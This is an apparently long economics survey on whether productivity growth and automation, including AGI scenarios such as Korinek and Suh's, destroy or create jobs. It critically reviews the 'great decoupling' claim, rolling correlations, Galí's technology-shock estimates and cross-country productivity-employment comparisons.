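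The formula assumes that existing jobs benefit from new technology, as when a firm installs better software. In *Growth and Unemployment*, Aghion and Howitt (1994) consider technology that requires workers to move to new jobs. For example, a job might bring in £100 a day for as long as it lasts, while its wage starts at £80 and rises with growth in the rest of the economy. At 2 percent growth, the wage overtakes the revenue after about 11 years, and the firm closes the job. At 4 percent, that happens in under six years. If every worker then needs six months to find another job, and there is no other cause of job loss, unemployment is about 4 percent at the lower growth rate and about 8 percent at the higher one. Shorter-lived jobs also give firms less time to recover their hiring costs, so firms open fewer of them. Aghion and Howitt call this the creative destruction effect.

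Which effect is stronger depends on where growth comes from. The earlier discussion paper version of *Growth and Unemployment* distinguishes between growth driven by larger innovations, by more frequent innovations and by learning on the job. So, in principle, two countries could grow at the same rate but have different unemployment rates.

Training can also change how growth affects jobs. In the model in *The impact of TFP growth on the unemployment rate*, faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP, or output relative to labour and capital combined) leads more unskilled workers to seek training, and firms then update jobs instead of scrapping them. Faster growth lowers unemployment among workers who get training and raises it among unskilled workers who don't. With the model's parameters set to match data from rich countries, the capitalisation effect was the stronger one overall.

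### If machines can do nearly everything

All the mechanisms above depend on people doing some work better or more cheaply than machines. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work that labour does.

In earlier models, machines do some tasks and make workers more valuable in the others. *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) adds "advanced capital", which can also do those other tasks. In this model, as advanced capital spreads, it pushes people out of one task after another, and wages gradually fall to zero. This pessimistic result follows from the assumption that no kind of work stays permanently beyond the reach of machines.

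Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allow for both outcomes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can.) Tasks differ in how much computing they need, and an advancing frontier separates the tasks machines can do from those they can't. Tasks are complements, so a shortage in one holds back total output. In a simple case of their model, output follows this formula:

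1 / output = m² / K + (1 − m)² / L

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and m is the share of tasks that machines can do. The table shows an illustrative economy with three units of capital and one of labour. In any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
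| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

At first automation more than doubles the wage, because people concentrate on the tasks only they can do, and those tasks limit output. Later, too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Once 75 percent of tasks are automated, labour is no longer scarce and a worker's output is worth no more than a machine's, even though the other tasks still need people.

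More capital delays this. If the economy had six units of capital when machines could do 70 percent of tasks, the wage would be 3.05 instead of 1.40. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

In this model, wages adjust until firms employ everybody, so workers are harmed through low pay. Some would lose their jobs if wages fell below a legal minimum or below what people would accept.

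In the long run, the effect on wages depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever as long as enough very hard tasks remain, but they eventually collapse if there are too few.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", automation proceeds steadily, and output and wages keep rising. In two AGI scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is up to about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once investment catches up, because a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate remains. A later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of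 AI* (2024), keeps the four scenarios and puts growth in business as usual at about 2 percent a year.

The dates are assumptions in the simulations, not predictions. Korinek and Suh took them from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Wages do worse if minerals or other fixed resources limit growth, and better if machines also speed up innovation. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and with enough of these "nostalgic jobs" wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

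Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks will protect workers from automation as they have in the past, because they think most new jobs recombine old abilities. Someone who writes prompts for an AI system, for instance, has to decide what they want, put it in writing, and read and judge the result. Once machines have these abilities, they can do the new jobs too.

Past automation is somewhat reassuring because it nearly always replaced only some of an occupation's tasks. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. But most machines in that period could do only a few things each. Bessen applied this finding only to the 10 or 20 years after 2018, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

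## Did employment stop following productivity after 1980?

In 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee used a chart to argue that there had been a "great decoupling". Critics have disputed when the chart's lines diverge, the choice of data series, and the blame Brynjolfsson and McAfee put on computers. Other economists have looked for a similar break in more countries.

### The claim

McAfee's slide set *A Wicked Flip?* has a version of the chart with four American series from 1947 to 2012, each starting at 100: labour productivity, real GDP per head, private employment and median family income. In *The Great Decoupling of the US Economy*, McAfee (2012) says that all four measures rose together for more than three decades and then diverged in two stages. From the early 1980s, median income grew more slowly than the rest, although jobs were still plentiful. After the 2001 recession, employment also began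 to lag well behind GDP and productivity.

McAfee dates the break in incomes to roughly 1980, and the gap between pay and productivity needs a separate explanation. The break in jobs came about 20 years later. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put it at the end of the 1990s in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, and MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) describes productivity and employment as diverging from 2000 on Brynjolfsson's chart.

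Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that computers and robots replace people, starting with routine manual and clerical tasks. In their account, as machines get cheaper and more capable, employers in more and more occupations would rather buy technology than hire, so output per hour keeps rising while jobs and wages stall. They expected the gap to widen as computing costs fell, and thought machines would eventually undercut workers in China and India too. They accepted that tax changes, other policies, globalisation and offshoring also played a part. In a 2013 debate described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013), McAfee called technology partially responsible for the decline in jobs.

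Some labour economists doubted that technology explained the weak job figures. David Autor told MIT Technology Review that employment had sagged from 2000 and that nobody knew why. He saw little evidence that computers had caused this, and he also doubted that productivity had grown strongly in the preceding decade. Richard Freeman thought it unlikely that technology could change so many industries fast enough to account for the figures.

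### Had the gap been there all along?

The economist Jared Bernstein, who had drawn a similar chart earlier, called the gap the "jaws of the snake". *It's Not About the Machines*, a critique from The Breakthrough Institute, rebuilt the chart from official data and found that the gap had been open for more than 30 years.

Maddison's American growth rates support this. With output per hour and employment both set to 100 in 1950, output per hour reached about 189 by 1973 and employment about 141. From 1973 to 1998, employment grew slightly faster than productivity. The gap therefore opened in the golden age, when the two lines supposedly moved together. Maddison counts farm workers, whose numbers were falling, so the private job count in McAfee's chart probably grew somewhat faster, but the lines were never very close.

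The critic also objected to labour productivity as a measure of technology, because it rises whenever workers have more capital to work with. In the 2007–09 recession, for example, firms cut hours but kept their buildings, so capital per hour jumped. Less skilled workers lost their jobs first, which raised the average skill of those who remained. Both changes kept output per hour up without any new technology.

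Total factor productivity leaves out the contribution of extra capital. When the critic plots it in place of labour productivity, it grows at about the same rate as private employment for three decades after 1947. From about 1979, employment grows faster, which is a decoupling in the opposite direction from the one seen with labour productivity. Manufacturing's share of private jobs outside farming fell from about 40 percent in 1947 to 11 percent in 2010, while the share of services rose from 16 percent to more than 52 percent.

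This is decent evidence that technological progress did not speed up after 1980, but weaker evidence that technology did not harm workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, the machines that hurt workers most are barely cheaper than the people they replace, so they would add little to total factor productivity.

### Why two lines can part without a cause

If productivity grew at a constant 2 percent a year and employment at a constant 1.5 percent, with both starting at 100 in 1947, the gap between them would be 14 points after 20 years, 39 after 40 and 99 after 65. A 14-point gap is hard to see on a chart that runs to 450, as McAfee's does, so the two lines would appear to move together for decades and then separate.

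Employment and productivity need not grow at the same rate. Over decades, employment depends largely on how many people want work, and productivity depends on technology, skills and capital. If population growth slows, employment growth slows too, even if the effect of productivity on jobs has not changed.

Long periods in which employment and productivity move together are also weak evidence that the two are connected. The statistician Yule showed in 1926 that unrelated series often appear to be connected. In one of his examples, reproduced in *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016), the share of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate in England and Wales between 1866 and 1911.

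The problem can arise without a steady trend. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the one before plus a random step. Zhu and Xie (2026) explain in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that correlations between two such series average zero but have a standard deviation of about 0.49. Large correlations are therefore common, and longer samples do not make them rarer. Each random step affects every later value, so an extra year of data is not an independent observation.

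American productivity and employment both grew over most of the period, so a high correlation was likely whether or not one caused the other. Their match before 2000 is therefore poor evidence that productivity gains were creating jobs, nor is the later gap good evidence that they stopped. Comparing growth rates period by period would be more informative.

Brynjolfsson (2014), in *The Great Decoupling*, states the claim using the employment rate instead of the number of jobs. This removes the effect of population growth, but the employment rate can't go above 100 percent, so productivity must eventually outgrow it in any country that keeps getting more productive. That limit doesn't explain why the rate fell more than five points during the 2007–09 recession and had regained only half a point by late 2012.

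### What slowed in the 2000s?

Hiring really did slow after 2000, however one draws the chart. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s*, Lawrence Mishel used the growth identity to look for the reason. Bernstein (2014), in *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right*, sets out the sums for the whole economy, in percent a year:

| Business cycle | Output | Output per hour | Hours |
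| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989–2000 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Growth in hours fell by 1.2 points, 0.9 from slower output growth and 0.3 from faster productivity growth. Bernstein calculates that the country would have had seven million more full-time jobs if output had kept growing at 3.3 percent. That assumes productivity would have grown no faster. If half of the extra output had come from higher productivity, as in Verdoorn's relationship, the gain would have been closer to three and a half million.

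Mishel blames the collapse of the technology-share and housing bubbles, and governments that did too little in response. Bernstein adds the period's large trade deficits.

The identity cannot rule out the possibility that technology slowed output by displacing workers, who then spend less. Bernstein finds this implausible, since firms would have no reason to adopt technology that cost both jobs and growth for a whole business cycle. This argument is weak because a firm can profit from a machine even when the lost spending of its former workers hurts other firms.

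Mishel has better evidence. In the late 1990s, productivity grew 2.4 percent a year, faster than in the 2000s, and hours grew 1.9 percent, the fastest of any period in the comparison. Investment in capital, including software, grew only about half as fast in the 2000s as in the 1980s or 1990s, though one would expect a wave of automation to speed it up. Bernstein concedes, however, that computing power had become so cheap that firms could buy more of it for less.

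Miller and Atkinson (2013), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, published by a technology policy institute in Washington, argue instead that demography and culture set the size of the workforce, and that job growth slowed largely because women's 30-year move into paid work had peaked. They point out that jobs grew quickly in the 1970s and early 1980s even though productivity growth was weak. Demography can explain a gradual slowdown, but not a five-point drop in the employment rate during one recession.

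They also cite a count by the McKinsey Global Institute, a business research group, of American periods between 1929 and 2009. Productivity rose while employment fell in only 1 percent of the 71 ten-year periods and in 8 percent of the 76 five-year periods. By this count, strictly jobless growth has been very rare in the United States. But the periods overlap, and 80 years contain only eight separate decades. Population growth also raises employment over most decades, so the count is weak evidence on whether productivity helped.

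### Growth per head and the employment rate

In *Have jobs and wages stopped rising?*, Compagnucci, Gentili and colleagues (2021) studied rich countries from 1970 to 2015 using STAN, the OECD's industry database. They report that the relationship between growth in GDP per head and jobs was positive for a long time after the Second World War, but has been zero or negative since the mid-1980s. They attribute this change to productivity decoupling from both pay and labour utilisation, meaning how much the population works.

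The claim about utilisation is largely arithmetic. Growth in GDP per head very nearly equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked per head. If GDP per head keeps growing while hours per head stagnate, productivity must have grown faster than hours. Explaining the gap between GDP growth and hours growth by the gap between productivity growth and hours growth is therefore close to restating the finding. The claim about pay is separate and does not follow from the identity.

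In their recent Cambridge book, Compagnucci and colleagues present evidence for the break in a plot with four quadrants. The horizontal axis is growth in GDP per head, and the vertical axis is the change in the employment rate. Each point is one country in one year between 1970 and 2019. The table gives the percentage of points in each quadrant. Some rows add up to 99 because of rounding.

| Countries | Growth, employment rate up | Growth, employment rate down | Both down | Output per head down, employment rate up |
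| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, France, Austria, Belgium | 61 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| Nordic countries and the Netherlands | 59 | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece | 51 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 60 | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| US, Canada, UK, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand | 63 | 21 | 13 | 3 |
| Japan, South Korea | 66 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Colombia | 66 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
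| China, India, Indonesia | 50 | 47 | 2 | 1 |

According to the book, the traditional reading of Okun's law implies that growth and the employment rate should move in the same direction at every data point. They do at about 70 percent of the points. Outside Latin America, more than a quarter of the points combine growth with a falling employment rate, mostly in 2000–2019.

Okun's law compares growth with its trend, not with zero, so it does not predict that every point in the plot will match. In a country with trend growth of 2 percent, a year of 1 percent growth should bring higher unemployment and probably a lower employment rate. That year would count as a failure of the law in the plot, even though it fits the law.

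Arithmetic also determines much of where the points fall. If the employment rate covers the whole population, growth in GDP per head is growth in output per worker plus growth in the employment rate. The employment rate therefore falls during growth whenever output per worker grows faster than GDP per head. Suppose that output per worker grows 2 percent every year and the employment rate changes at random, with no trend and a standard deviation of 1 percent a year. GDP per head and the employment rate would both rise in 50 percent of years and both fall in 2 percent. In the other 48 percent, GDP per head would rise while the employment rate fell. These shares are almost exactly those for China, India and Indonesia, yet in this example growth has no effect on employment, and employment has no tendency to fall.

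If output per worker grows only 1 percent a year, the share of years with growth and a falling employment rate drops to 34 percent, because the same falls in employment more often make growth negative. Slower productivity growth in rich countries should therefore have made such years less common, other things equal. If they became more common after 2000, as the book suggests, arithmetic alone probably doesn't explain the change.

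But the book's count may exaggerate the change. The years 2000–2019 make up 20 of the 50 in the plot, and probably a larger share of the points, since several of the Eastern European countries did not exist as separate states before the 1990s. Compagnucci and colleagues argue that the weaker link is not limited to recoveries, but a plot of separate years does not establish that, because single years can't distinguish jobless growth from a jobless recovery.

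The employment rate rose in 57 to 68 percent of years in the rich-country groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 article's claim that growth and jobs have had no positive relationship since the mid-1980s. The plot starts in 1970, so it doesn't show that the link was stronger in the golden age. The share of the population in work barely changed in Western Europe then and fell in France, so France must have had many years of growth with a falling employment rate well before computers could have caused them.

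The date of the break is uncertain too. The 2021 article puts it in the mid-1980s, while the book says that the link held until the 1990s. The book also cites work that finds a fall in the volatility of American output in early 1984, but output could become steadier without growth creating fewer jobs per unit. The plot fits the later date better, because a break in the mid-1980s should have produced many cases of growth with falling employment between 1985 and 1999.

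### Rolling correlations

Škare and Škare (2017), in *Is the Great Decoupling Real?*, followed the relationship over time in ten countries from 1950 to 2014: the United States, Canada, Japan and seven in Western Europe. They began by extracting a smooth trend from each series with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics. The filter chooses the trend that makes this total as small as possible:

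sum of (data − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The squared gaps between data and trend keep the line close to the data, and the squared changes in slope keep it smooth. A larger λ gives a smoother line. Škare and Škare then calculated the correlation between the productivity and employment trends within a limited span of years that they moved forward through the period.

The correlation between productivity and employment was strongly positive at first and turned strongly negative in every country. In the United States, Canada and Italy, it went from about +0.99 to −0.85 or lower after 1980. In Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, it turned negative around 1970. Japan's correlation was briefly negative around 1980 and has been lastingly negative since 1995. Norway's turned negative in 1978 and positive again in 2012. The correlation between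 productivity and pay stayed positive almost everywhere, although the abstract reports a decoupling of pay in all ten countries.

These numbers carry little information, although they look like very strong evidence. Over a decade or so, a smooth trend is almost a straight line, and the correlation between two such lines is close to +1 if both rise and close to −1 if one rises and the other falls. Suppose productivity grows 2 percent a year. If employment growth drops from 3 percent a year to 0.1 percent, the correlation stays close to +1. If employment growth then slips to −0.1 percent, the correlation falls to nearly −1. The method would miss most of the slowdown in hiring that Brynjolfsson and McAfee described and would make a trivial decline look like a complete reversal.

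Škare and Škare ran six kinds of test on each series and found that every series was non-stationary, meaning that it has no stable average to return to. Such series often correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. Comparing growth rates would have reduced this problem, but they correlated the levels of the trends and gave no margins of error.

The filter uses later as well as earlier data to set each year's trend, as *Successive one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with incremental filtering algorithm* (2023) explains, so a sudden drop in 1980 would start to pull the trend down before 1980. According to *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l1 filtering method* (2025), the econometrician James Hamilton objected in 2018 that the filter cannot accurately capture the process that generated the data. Škare and Škare state neither their value of λ nor the length of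 their span, and both affect the dates they find.

The most serious problem is that it is unclear which jobs Škare and Škare counted. They describe their main employment series as covering the whole economy in their list of data, but as manufacturing employment in their account of the charts. The American series can hardly cover the whole economy, because American employment and productivity both rose between 1973 and 1998, so the correlation should have stayed positive for most of the 1980s and 1990s. Manufacturing fits much better, since the Breakthrough Institute's critic dates the peak in American factory jobs to June 1979, almost exactly when the correlation turns negative. The switch they found probably marks the time when factories began to shed workers while output per hour kept rising, which Bessen explains by saturated demand for manufactured goods.

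## Do countries and periods with faster productivity growth have fewer jobs?

Two smooth trends nearly always look related, which was the main fault in Škare and Škare's correlations. Comparing growth rates avoids this problem, but the answer still depends on what is compared. Hours worked usually fall in the year after technology improves, or at least they did until the 1980s. Over several years, faster productivity growth goes with higher employment and lower unemployment. Yet countries that add jobs quickly have often had slow productivity growth. These findings can all be true because the first concerns a one-off improvement, the second a faster trend, and the third a difference between countries.

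### The first year after technology improves

In a boom, output per hour and employment usually rise together, but this is weak evidence of how technology affects jobs. Firms that keep their staff through a slump don't have enough work for them, so output per hour falls, and it recovers when orders pick up. Economists who want to measure the effect of technology have to separate it from the effect of demand.

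The Spanish economist Jordi Galí proposed a way to do so. Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, starts from a standard production function, in which doubling both inputs doubles output:

output = F(capital, A × hours)

A is the level of technology. Dividing by hours gives

output per hour = A × F(k, 1), where k = capital / (A × hours)

In the long run, firms invest until capital earns the return that savers require, which determines k. A burst of government spending or a cut in interest rates can move k away from that value only temporarily, so only a change in A can alter output per hour permanently. Galí therefore defines a technology shock as a surprise that permanently changes output per hour.

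The estimation uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts productivity and hours from their recent values. Each quarter's prediction errors mix technology shocks with other shocks, and the data alone can't determine how to separate them. Galí separates them by assuming that the other shocks have no long-run effect on productivity.

Galí and Rabanal (2005), in *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations*, repeated the test on quarterly American data from 1948 to 2002. After a technology shock, hours fall at once and take more than a year to recover to roughly their earlier level. Output rises only a little at first. The usual explanation is that prices are slow to fall, so customers do not yet buy much more and firms need fewer hours to fill their orders.

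The result mattered because many economists then believed that technology caused most booms and slumps. In their theory, output and hours rise together when technology improves. Over the business cycle, output and hours have a correlation of 0.88, but Galí and Rabanal estimate a correlation of −0.08 for the movements caused by technology. They estimate that technology accounts for only 5 percent of the cyclical variation in hours and 7 percent of that in output.

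Basu, Fernald and Kimball used a different method and also found that labour falls sharply when technology improves and recovers later. They measured technology by starting from total factor productivity and removing the effects of idle machines, varying effort and imperfect competition. Their measure has a correlation of 0.45 with Galí's technology shocks and almost none with his other shocks, which is decent evidence that Galí's method picks up technology. Galí also found that employment fell after a technology shock in every G7 country except Japan, and that the fall was larger and lasted longer in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom than in the United States.

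### How secure is the fall in hours?

The best-known challenge is about how to treat slow drift in the data. Galí used quarterly changes in hours. In *What Happens After a Technology Shock?* (2003), Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson objected that hours per person cannot drift without limit, since a day has only so many hours. They used the level of hours per person instead and found that hours rose after a technology shock. They put the odds at about two to one in favour of their version. In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2004), they used the measure of technology built by Basu, Fernald and Kimball, who had found that hours fell, and again found that hours rose.

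Galí and Rabanal reran the test six ways:

| Labour measure | Treatment of drift | Hours just after the shock | Statistically significant? | Technology's share of cyclical variation in hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per adult | Quarterly changes | Fall | Yes | 5% |
| Hours per adult | Levels | Rise slightly | No | 11% |
| Hours per adult | Levels, minus a curved trend | Fall | Yes | 5% |
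| Total hours | Quarterly changes | Fall | Yes | 6% |
| Total hours | Levels | Fall | Yes | 36% |
| Total hours | Levels, minus a curved trend | Fall | Yes | 36% |

Hours rise in only one version, and by too little to distinguish from zero. When the number of people employed is used instead of hours, it falls in every version. The share that technology explains varies much more between versions than the direction of the effect does.

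A plausible reason the levels version goes wrong is that productivity growth and hours per person both move slowly, and slow movements that happen to overlap can look like cause and effect, much as in the rolling correlations. In *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, a survey of this research, Ramey reports that John Fernald allowed for lasting shifts in the rate of productivity growth, and that Francis and Ramey allowed for the baby boom, which affected both productivity growth and hours per person over decades. Both corrections turned the rise in hours back into a fall.

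Another objection is that things other than technology can change output per hour permanently. A lasting cut in taxes on capital makes firms want more capital per worker. Uhlig, in *Do Technology Shocks Lead to a Fall in Total Hours Worked?*, adds "leisure at the workplace": if people gradually come to spend less of the working day chatting, measured output per hour rises permanently even though no machine has improved. Uhlig instead looked for the shocks that matter most for productivity over a medium horizon, and found that hours hardly move at first and then rise a little. Mertens and Ravn allowed for tax changes and found that hours rose in the short run. But Galí and Rabanal compared their technology shocks with two measures of capital taxes and found correlations of −0.06 and 0.12, too small to matter. Francis and co-authors used a method close to Uhlig's and found that hours fell.

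The fall in hours worked after technology improves has faded. Cardi and Restout (2025), in *Why Hours Worked Decline Less after Technology Shocks?*, estimate from data on 17 OECD countries that a permanent 1 percent improvement in technology immediately cut hours by 0.31 percent before 1992 and had no effect on them afterwards. Over the whole period from 1970 to 2017, the immediate fall averaged 0.15 percent.

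Cardi and Restout's explanation is that the effect on hours depends on where technology improves. If it improves equally in industries that trade internationally and in those that don't, such as most services, hours fall 0.47 percent. If it improves mainly in the trading industries, hours rise 0.31 percent, because demand shifts towards services that still need just as much labour, and firms there raise pay to attract workers. Uneven improvements account for 7 percent of the unpredictable variation in technology growth before 1992 and more than 44 percent after. Weighting the two responses by these shares gives a rough average response of about −0.42 before 1992 and −0.13 after. Both estimates are too negative, but the change of 0.29 points is close to the 0.31 that Cardi and Restout observed.

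Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2024), in *The Changing Nature of Technology Shocks*, find that hours worked in the United States fell after a technology shock between 1954 and 1983 and rose after one between 1984 and 2019. Unemployment moved the opposite way in each period. But total factor productivity rises significantly only 11 quarters after the shock, when hours have already moved. The rise in hours in the later period may come from firms hiring and investing because they expect better technology. It is therefore weak evidence about how higher productivity affects jobs once it arrives.

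Even with that caveat, the change is evidence against the great decoupling. In both studies, hours fell less than before after improvements in technology, or started to rise. If computers had made productivity gains more harmful to jobs after 1980, hours should have fallen further.

### Over several years

Before Galí's paper appeared, Blanchard, Solow and Wilson (1995) had asked how long higher productivity keeps unemployment up. They used measures of demand to predict employment, estimated how much of productivity growth came from swings in demand, and treated the rest as technology. According to Galí and Rabanal's summary, a rise in productivity from this remaining part raises unemployment for about three quarters, after which unemployment quickly returns to its original level.

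So a single productivity improvement seems to reduce employment for about a year, with no lasting effect. But after 1973 productivity grew more slowly for decades, which raises the question of how a lasting change in its growth rate affects employment. Pissarides and Vallanti studied this in *Productivity Growth and Employment* (2004), using annual data for the United States, Japan and 12 European Union countries. When total factor productivity growth speeds up, employment falls in the first year, as in the short-run studies, then rises above its starting point and keeps climbing for a few more years. By their estimates, changes in productivity growth explain almost all of the shift in trend unemployment in the United States between 1965 and 1995, and much of the shift in Europe.

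Pissarides and Vallanti also used their estimates to choose between the capitalisation effect, in which growth makes jobs worth more to employers, and creative destruction. In their model, existing jobs can use a share λ of new technology, and firms have to create new jobs to use the rest. Creative destruction requires a low λ. They estimate that λ is between 0.96 and 1, so almost all new technology reaches people in the jobs they already have. The published version, *The impact of TFP growth on steady-state unemployment* (2007), still concludes that faster growth strongly reduces unemployment.

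Their model accounts for at most half of the effect they estimate, so something else, such as strong demand, may be raising both productivity growth and employment. Productivity growth also slowed in most rich countries at about the same time, in the 1970s, when oil prices jumped and governments began to put controlling inflation ahead of full employment. Fourteen countries over 30 years therefore provide fewer independent tests than there are observations.

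In Landmann's account, unemployment can also rise because workers keep asking for the pay rises they are used to when productivity growth slows. If productivity growth drops from 3 percent to 1 percent and real wages keep growing 3 percent, labour costs per unit of output rise 2 percent a year, and firms employ fewer people. The effect should fade as pay claims adjust. Pissarides and Vallanti note that Phelps, and Ball and Moffitt, likewise expect faster productivity growth to raise employment only for a time.

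Yet some evidence points to a lasting effect. *Technological Growth and Hours in the Long Run* compares countries whose technological progress slowed at different times and by different amounts. A one-percentage-point drop in trend growth goes with a 1 to 3 percent fall in trend hours, even after allowing for taxes. In a country with 100 million full-time jobs, that fall equals the hours of one to three million jobs.

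Marco Gallegati, Mauro Gallegati, James Ramsey and Willi Semmler tried to separate the short-run and long-run effects of productivity growth in post-war American data using wavelets, a technique that splits a series into fast and slow movements. They concluded that productivity growth raises unemployment in the short and medium run and lowers it in the long run. Pissarides and Vallanti also found that it lowers unemployment in the long run, though in their results the initial rise is shorter. But the post-war period contains only two or three waves of 20 or 30 years, so the long-run result probably rests on little more than the low unemployment of the 1960s, the high unemployment of the 1970s and 1980s, and the boom of the 1990s.

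### American business cycles since 1948

A simpler method is to compare whole business cycles, measured from peak to peak so that recessions do not distort the result. The Economic Policy Institute's *Fast productivity growth and lower unemployment do not trade off* does this for the United States. Productivity growth is the annual percentage change in output per hour in nonfarm business, and the change in unemployment is in percentage points a year.

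| Cycle beginning | Productivity growth | Change in unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1948, Q4 | 4.11 | −0.28 |
| 1953, Q2 | 2.37 | +0.39 |
| 1957, Q3 | 2.76 | +0.36 |
| 1960, Q2 | 3.05 | −0.18 |
| 1969, Q4 | 2.94 | +0.30 |
| 1973, Q4 | 1.17 | +0.25 |
| 1980, Q1 | 2.24 | +0.73 |
| 1981, Q3 | 1.68 | −0.19 |
| 1990, Q3 | 2.38 | −0.14 |
| 2001, Q1 | 2.41 | +0.08 |
| 2007, Q4 | 1.45 | −0.10 |
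| 2019, Q4 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.15, so unemployment fell very slightly more in cycles with fast productivity growth. With only 12 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.5. Without the cycle that began in 1948, which includes the Korean War, the correlation is +0.16.

Even so, that range makes it unlikely that fast productivity growth regularly brings rising unemployment, because a strong link of that kind would show up even in a dozen cycles. The cycles that began in 1953 and 1990 had almost the same productivity growth, yet unemployment rose in one and fell in the other, so other forces mattered more. But the table does not show whether faster productivity growth has a mild benefit, a mild harm or no effect.

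It also gives the 18 months from early 1980 the same weight as the 12 years from late 2007. The last cycle is unfinished, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.48 percent in the table.

A weak correlation also does not mean that productivity has no effect on jobs. The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates when unemployment is high and raises them when inflation threatens. If it did this perfectly, unemployment at each peak would be about the same however technology changed, and the table would show no correlation even if productivity gains destroyed many jobs before the Federal Reserve responded.

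### Countries that add jobs and countries that add output per hour

Comparisons between countries seem to support the pessimists. In Maddison's figures for 1973 to 1998, hours worked grew in the United States and shrank in Western Europe, while output per hour grew faster in Western Europe. Landmann writes that this led people in the 1990s to ask whether the United States had achieved its "employment miracle" only by accepting slow productivity growth.

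A trade-off between productivity growth and jobs is hard to find before 1973. In that period Japan had the fastest growth in both output per hour and hours worked, and Western Europe had faster productivity growth than the United States with much lower unemployment. Both comparisons are harder to interpret because Europe and Japan were catching up and had more technology to copy.

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Felipe and colleagues criticise the regressions in which Autor and Salomons explain employment growth by productivity growth. Because employment growth is output growth minus productivity growth, such a regression leaves out one term of an identity. Its slope has to be:

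slope = (covariance of output growth and productivity growth / variance of productivity growth) − 1

If output grows at the same rate everywhere, the slope is exactly −1, because each extra point of productivity growth comes with one point less employment growth. If countries instead follow Verdoorn's relationship in McCombie's round numbers, where productivity growth is 1.0 plus half of output growth, the slope is exactly +1. The slope therefore mostly reflects how output behaved. Felipe and colleagues make this criticism of a study that found productivity good for jobs, but it applies equally to the studies that found a trade-off. Measurement error also makes a trade-off look stronger, because overcounting new workers means understating output per worker.

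Even a real trade-off may be temporary. In the abstract of *Is There a Tradeoff between Unemployment and Productivity Growth?*, Gordon (1995) calls the contrast between a productive, jobless Europe and an America with the reverse problem "facile". If a rise in wage costs leads firms to cut employment by 6 percent, the remaining workers have more machines each. Output per worker then rises about 2 percent, assuming capital receives a third of income. But firms with fewer workers need fewer machines, so they invest less. Once capital has also shrunk by 6 percent, output per worker is back where it started, but employment is still 6 percent lower. Gordon finds that the only significant effect of higher unemployment is slower growth of capital, which holds back output per hour.

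Job growth may also slow measured productivity growth. Suppose a country has 100 workers who each produce £50 of goods an hour, and over five years it adds 10 workers with little experience who each produce £30. Average output per hour falls from £50 to about £48.20, which lowers measured productivity growth by roughly 0.7 percentage points a year. Nobody has become less productive, and the country produces more than before. Baby boomers and millions of women joined the American labour force in the 1970s, which probably explains some of the country's poor productivity growth in that decade. The effect should reverse as newcomers gain experience.

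Andrea De Michelis, Marcello Estevão and Beth Anne Wilson (2013) found a strong negative correlation across countries between growth in labour and growth in total factor productivity over the medium and long run. To test which one drives the other, they isolated changes in hours that did not result from changes in productivity, and found that faster growth in hours still slowed productivity growth. Their explanation is that employers have little reason to economise on labour when applicants are plentiful, but have to when the workforce is shrinking, as in Japan. That would produce the negative correlation even if technology destroyed no jobs.

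The trade-off between productivity growth and job growth has also appeared and disappeared over time. Beaudry and Collard's *The Employment-Productivity Tradeoff around the 1980s* treats it as a medium-run phenomenon. In 2005, Paul Cavelaars published an article titled *Has the Tradeoff Between Productivity Gains and Job Growth Disappeared?* The American boom of the late 1990s had given good reason to think so, since productivity and hours both grew fast and unemployment was very low. From 2000 to 2007, American productivity kept growing quickly while hours barely grew, which on its own would suggest that the trade-off had returned. But output growth had also fallen, from about 4.3 percent a year to 2.4. In the identity that sets hours growth equal to output growth minus productivity growth, that fall accounts for the whole slowdown in hours.

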